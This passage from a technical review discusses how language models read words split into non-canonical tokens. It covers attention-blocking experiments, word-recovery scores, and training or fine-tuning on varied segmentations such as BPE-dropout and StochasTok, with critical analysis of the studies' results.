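In Yang and colleagues' experiment, blocking attention between letters of the same word lowered accuracy substantially when the blocking began in the early layers, and far less when it began later. When they blocked it in only the first five layers and measured word recovery in all layers, recovery scores fell in every model and on every set of questions. The letters could attend to one another again from the sixth layer on, but this apparently didn't make up for the earlier blocking.

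This is better evidence than the subtraction because it doesn't depend on choosing the right vector for each word. It fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that attention carries information between the pieces of a word in the early layers. Wei and colleagues had found that Llama models, including the 3B model used here, have attention heads that focus on the pieces of a scrambled word. Attention to those pieces rose and fell repeatedly through the network, so it wasn't confined to the early layers. But the blocking experiment shows that models can do without most of the later attention within words.

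However, the accuracy test exaggerates the contrast between early and late layers because the blocking always continues to the end of the network. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, starting at the first layer blocks attention in all of them, while starting at layer 20 blocks it in only nine. An early start would therefore do more harm even if every layer mattered equally. Geva and colleagues avoided this problem by moving a fixed-width window of blocked layers through the network, nine layers wide in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The small effect of a late start does show that the last layers matter little. To show that the first five matter most for accuracy, the researchers would have to block only those layers, as they did for the recovery score, and count correct answers.

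The printed formula also blocks each letter's attention to itself, although the description mentions only attention to the other letters. If the experiment used the formula as printed, some of the damage may come from blocking self-attention rather than from preventing the letters from being combined.

### Asking for the capital of France

Blocking so much attention might simply break the model. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave a model the question "What is the capital of France?" in single characters and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". These are some of the probabilities for its next token:

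| Next token | Normal attention | Attention blocked within "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 99.98% | 18.1% |
| Rome | under 0.001% | 16.9% |
| Berlin | under 0.001% | 11.7% |
| Madrid | under 0.001% | 6.6% |
| Toronto | under 0.001% | 4.7% |
| Frankfurt | under 0.001% | 3.8% |

The model still treated the question as asking for a city, and mostly for a capital, but it was now uncertain about the country. One would expect this if the blocking had prevented it from recognising "France" and left the rest of its processing intact.

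"Paris" was still the most probable answer, perhaps because it is a good guess for any question about a capital. But the model may also have used some information about the letters. Later positions, such as the question mark, could still attend to all six letters, so the model could have combined them there. "Frankfurt" may be evidence of this, since it isn't a capital but begins with the same four letters as "France".

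The example is encouraging, but it blocks attention within only one word, while the benchmark experiment blocks it within every word at once, which could be much more disruptive. A good control for the benchmarks would shift the groups by a few letters, so that each covered the end of one word and the beginning of the next. If the damage came from preventing the model from rebuilding words, the shifted groups should do considerably less harm, because more of the letters within each word could still attend to one another.

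### Why the score doesn't predict robustness

Across model families, models that recover more words do not lose less accuracy, although they should if models need to recover words in order to answer. Qwen recovered 51% to 55% of canonical tokens, depending on the questions, and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy with character-level input. Llama recovered 56% to 71% and lost 31 to 36 points.

Qwen's result is especially hard to explain because the model recovered at most 39% of tokens with five or more characters, yet lost very little accuracy on ARC-Easy. These longer tokens include most of the words that carry the meaning of a science question. Either Qwen recognises many words that the score misses, or it can answer most of these questions without fully rebuilding their key words.

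The first possibility is plausible because Qwen 7B is the only one of the three models with separate input and output matrices. Its hidden states start out resembling the input vectors and have to suit the output vectors by the last layer, so a word that Qwen assembles in between may no longer look much like its input embedding. Gemma and Llama use one matrix for both, so the same method may detect more of their words. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that a shared matrix is more like the output matrix of a comparable model with separate matrices than like its input matrix, so the scores of the three models don't measure quite the same thing.

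The logit lens has a similar problem. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that what it reveals varies between models and even between layers. In two of the models they tested, the most probable token according to the lens was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a trained transformation to each layer's hidden states to make them comparable with those of the last layer. A similar transformation, trained on canonical text to identify the current word, could make recovery scores fairer to compare.

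Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between families but note that, within families, the larger, more robust models recover more words in the early layers. This held for Qwen even though only the 7B model, of the three sizes tested, has separate matrices, so separate matrices evidently don't prevent the score from detecting words early. Timing could matter because a model has fewer layers left to use a word it recovers late. That may help explain why Gemma, which recovers words early, is so much more robust than Llama. It doesn't explain why Mistral 7B is far less robust than Qwen 7B, since the two recover words about equally well.

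The pattern within families is also weak evidence that early recovery causes robustness, because larger models do better at nearly everything. They may both recover words earlier and be better at answering questions when some words are unclear. Comparing questions within a single model would avoid this problem. If early recovery causes robustness, then among the questions a model answers correctly in canonical tokens, the ones it still gets right from letters alone should be those whose key words it recovers early.

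## Experiments that train models on varied segmentations

Nearly all the tests so far used models trained only on canonical segmentations. If such a model handles [c, at, s] poorly, it may lack training on segmentations like this, or the task may be hard for a transformer regardless of training. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying only the segmentation of the training text. They can also measure any loss in performance on canonical text, since a model trained partly on non-canonical segmentations gets less training on canonical ones.

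### Origins in machine translation

In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) trained translation models on varied segmentations to make them robust and to help them learn how words are composed, for example that "books" is "book" plus "s". Each time a sentence comes up in training, the program draws a new segmentation from a unigram tokenizer, which gives every segmentation a probability. "Hello world" might be [Hell, o, world] the first time and [H, ello, world] the next.

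Training on varied segmentations typically raised translation quality by one to two points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The gains were larger on text unlike the training data. An English-German model's score on patents, for instance, rose from 15.6 to 25.8. The largest dataset, English to Czech with 15 million sentence pairs, showed no significant gain.

Kudo also ran an early test of non-canonical input, translating 64 segmentations of each sentence and keeping the translation with the best score. This lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 25.8 for a Czech-English model trained on one segmentation per sentence, but only from 29.6 to 29.2 for a model trained on varied segmentations.

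BPE-dropout brings the same idea to BPE. Provilkov and colleagues skipped a tenth of the merges during training and none when translating with the finished model. This raised scores by up to 2.3 BLEU over ordinary BPE, but the gain shrank as the training data grew. For English to French, it fell from 1.5 points with 250,000 sentence pairs to 0.5 with 16 million. When they added typos to the input, the gain with 16 million pairs was 1.7 points, even though the model had never trained on typos, so training on split words evidently also helps with misspelled ones.

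### Splitting tokens during pretraining

StochasTok applies the idea to language models by repeatedly picking a random token and splitting it in two. If the vocabulary contains "h", "u", "g", "hu", "ug" and "hug", then "hug" can be split into [h, ug] or [hu, g]. The new tokens can be split too, so [h, ug] becomes [h, u, g] if "ug" is picked later. Picking a single letter changes nothing. The number of repetitions is a set fraction of the text's length, usually a tenth, so a text of 1,000 tokens gets at most 100 splits.

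*StochasTok* describes a 50-million-parameter model that was pretrained this way and then fine-tuned on canonically tokenized questions, such as which of four words contains the most n's. The model quickly learned to answer almost perfectly. The same model with ordinary pretraining remained far worse, and one pretrained with BPE-dropout came in between. Training the already pretrained GPT-2 for a few thousand more steps with random splits also helped, so developers don't have to pretrain a new model from scratch.

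Pretraining on varied segmentations also made the model's text more consistent. Sims and colleagues gave both versions the prompt "The chef sighed and put the" in six segmentations. The StochasTok model continued with "dish on the table" in five of the six cases, while the ordinary model wrote six different continuations, one of which began "au, and then he turned". The hidden states for different segmentations of a word moved closer together from layer to layer in the StochasTok model, but not in the ordinary one. Busigin and Pinter found that much larger models reassemble split words after ordinary training, so a small model may need explicit training on varied segmentations to learn what larger ones learn from canonical text.

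Training on varied segmentations seems to matter more than training on small tokens. In an experiment on adding numbers of up to three digits, a model trained on numbers split into single digits was nearly perfect on questions split the same way but got almost none right when they were split differently. The model trained with StochasTok was nearly perfect on all four segmentations tested, three of which it had not trained on.

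DeepSeek has also used random splitting in very large models, but only on a small class of tokens, those that combine punctuation with a line break. A model that always sees a full stop and a line break as one token is unlikely to predict a line break after a separate full stop, which is a problem when a prompt ends in a full stop. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers therefore split "a certain proportion" of these tokens at random. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the practice for a model trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Words keep their canonical tokenization in both, so these models don't show how randomly splitting words works at that scale.

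### Fine-tuning on split questions

Steger and colleagues repeated the 50-million-parameter experiment and split the test questions too. The model with varied pretraining did better at every level of splitting, but its accuracy still fell considerably as the splits increased. Splitting the fine-tuning questions as well removed most of that drop.

Fine-tuning was also enough for a model with ordinary pretraining. The researchers added a small set of weights to Llama 3.2 1B and trained those weights on 10,000 of the questions about letters. The table shows the model's accuracy on canonically tokenized test questions, and how many points it lost when they drew each question's segmentation uniformly from T(x).

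| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Splits per token | Canonical accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | 8.8 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | 4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 0.5 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.1 |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.6 |

One split for every two tokens was enough to remove the loss almost completely. Uniformly drawn segmentations split text at about half of all possible places, so the test questions were much more fragmented than most of the training questions. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of particular splits.

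The three rules differ because StochasTok is biased. Suppose it has split a token into two pieces, one of which can be split further in one way and the other in four. StochasTok picks either piece with equal probability, so the first piece's only split has a 50% chance and each of the other four has a 12.5% chance. A uniform draw would give each of the five splits a 20% chance. StochasTok also never produces some segmentations. StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-k have neither problem.

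Uniform-k does better at 0.1 splits partly because it is the only one of the three rules that moves canonical boundaries, as the test segmentations do. At 0.5 splits, the choice of rule hardly matters for random segmentations. It matters more when a search is used to find the segmentation most likely to cause an error. In that case, the gain came from reaching more segmentations rather than from making them equally likely.

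Kudo found that uniform sampling hurt translation, but the models were tested on the tokenizer's preferred segmentation, which uniformly sampled segmentations rarely resemble. Uniform sampling doesn't always hurt translation, since Cognetta and colleagues used it to improve on BPE-dropout.

The fine-tuning result is impressive but narrow. The training and test questions were of the same six kinds and used common English words. Splitting a word exposes its letters, which helps with these questions. When trained with the heaviest splitting, the model did better on split questions than on canonical ones, which would be unlikely on a test of science or reading. However, there is some evidence of a more general change, since fine-tuning on varied segmentations brought the hidden states for different segmentations of common words closer together, especially in the later layers, and canonical fine-tuning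 did not.

### Split examples in the prompt

Steger and colleagues also tried to get the benefit without changing any weights. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples followed by a new question, and took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The answers were always in canonical tokens. In the table, "split" means drawn uniformly from T(x).

| Benchmark | Everything canonical | Split question, canonical examples | Split question, split examples |
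|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in words | 83.9% | 70.3% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 78.1% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 92.0% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| HellaSwag | 54.8% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.4% | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| SocialIQA | 52.4% | 45.1% | 49.8% |

The middle column is perhaps the best evidence yet that base models can read split words. Llama 3.1 base models write mostly gibberish after single-character prompts, yet the one tested here kept 91% of its ARC-Easy accuracy when it only had to choose an answer. Some of that accuracy may come from answers that sound plausible whatever the question is. But plausibility can't explain the results on most of the letter questions, where the options are ordinary words and the right one depends on the question.

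Splitting the examples too recovered between 15% and 84% of the lost accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognise thousands of new token sequences, so part of the original loss probably wasn't a failure to recognise words. The examples may instead show the model that a sensible answer follows even when the question looks odd. The split examples had little effect on canonical questions, except on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 68.3% to 62.3%.

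### Thirty copies in English, tested in 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether training on varied segmentations of English text would help in other languages. They fine-tuned a model, evidently Qwen3 8B, on 1,116 English ARC questions and tested it on the translated versions from their 27-language study. Each training question appeared up to 30 times. In the most systematic version, every group of ten copies included one with the canonical segmentation, one split into single characters, and eight with length ratios spread between 1 and 3. As a control, they also trained on identical canonical copies.

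| Fine-tuning data | Canonical | Random | Characters | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.54% |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 8.97% |
| 10 canonical copies | 81.1% | 73.6% | 67.7% | 9.44% |
| 10 varied copies | 81.1% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 9.13% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.41% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.64% |

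They conclude that varied copies improve robustness across languages. Accuracy on random segmentations rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but canonical accuracy rose about as much, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The model therefore still loses about the same share of its accuracy when the segmentation is random. This also holds after correcting for guessing, since the model keeps about 88% of its above-chance accuracy both before and after.

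Training on thirty identical canonical copies, without varied segmentations, produced most of the improvement, including 2.9 of the 3.5 points gained on canonical questions and 1.9 of the 3.0 points gained on random ones. Thirty copies mean thirty times as many training steps, which is probably the main reason for the gains. Ghosh and Jyothi cite the gain from using ten canonical copies instead of one as evidence for training on multiple tokenizations, but all ten copies have the same tokenization.

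The remaining advantage of varied over canonical copies is 1.1 points on random segmentations and 1.3 on characters, which is small enough for chance in training to account for some of it. In another version, with eight unsorted random segmentations in each group of ten, accuracy on random segmentations fell by 0.6 points between 20 and 30 copies, for no obvious reason. The results support a weaker form of the claim fairly well, namely that canonical fine-tuning made the model slightly more dependent on canonical tokens and varied fine-tuning mostly prevented this.

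The effect may be much smaller than in Llama 3.2 1B because Qwen3 8B already handled split English questions well, so training on split English examples had little to correct. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, was also 40 times lower. Llama 3.1 8B lost far more accuracy than Qwen3 8B in the 27-language tests, so fine-tuning it on split text in the languages where it did worst would better test how much this kind of training can add.

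### The cost on canonical text

*StochasTok* reports no loss on standard benchmarks when the number of splits is a tenth of the number of tokens. Steger and colleagues found that the same small model did clearly worse when trained with five times as many splits. Perplexity on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 37.8% to 33.0%, and scores on three other benchmarks fell by two to five points. But perplexity on text with the same amount of splitting fell from 475 to 30, and accuracy on split ARC-Easy questions rose from 27.2% to 31.2%.

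The perplexity figures overstate the damage. With half as many splits as tokens, about a third of the original tokens get split. A model that learns this assigns about a third of a word's probability to its split forms. That alone multiplies perplexity on canonical text by roughly 1.5, and the measured increase was a factor of 1.8. The model probably also trained on less text, because splitting turns the same text into more tokens and both versions trained for the same number of steps. Steger and colleagues point out that the benchmarks have the same bias, because they compare the probabilities of answers in canonical tokens.

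Koutsiaris (2026), in *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share*, measured a much smaller penalty in models with about 3 and 11 million non-embedding parameters. Training with BPE-dropout increased the bits needed per byte of canonical text by 1.4%. When the text was segmented with only the first 2,048 tokens of the 32,768-token vocabulary, the ordinary model needed 2.37 bits per byte and the BPE-dropout model 1.93. Another model, trained on this small vocabulary and two larger ones, needed only 1.46, but this training increased the bits needed per byte of canonical text by 3.4%.

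Much of the loss in performance seems to come from training a model to write split words rather than to read them. In Provilkov and colleagues' largest experiment, varying the segmentation of only the source sentences raised BLEU from 34.4 to 34.8, but varying the translations as well lowered it to 33.7. Steger and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the questions in fine-tuning and keeping the answers canonical. In their Llama experiment, this gave canonical accuracy between 92.8% and 96.2%, compared with 94.0% for canonical fine-tuning. Reading and writing are harder to separate in ordinary pretraining, because the model has to predict every token it later reads.

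Fine-tuning on varied segmentations can also hurt performance. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) trained BERT models on a gigabyte of text or a little more. The best results usually came from using BPE-dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When there were few fine-tuning examples, using it only in fine-tuning could be worse than not using it at all, but this disadvantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Apparently, a model pretrained only on canonical segmentations needs a fair number of examples with varied segmentations before they help it with canonical text.

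Pretraining on varied segmentations would therefore do little to improve a large model's answers to ordinary questions if the model already handles most split words. Fine-tuning on split questions with canonically tokenized answers seems to need less compute to close the remaining gap, though the evidence that it closes the gap almost completely comes from a one-billion-parameter model tested on questions about letters.
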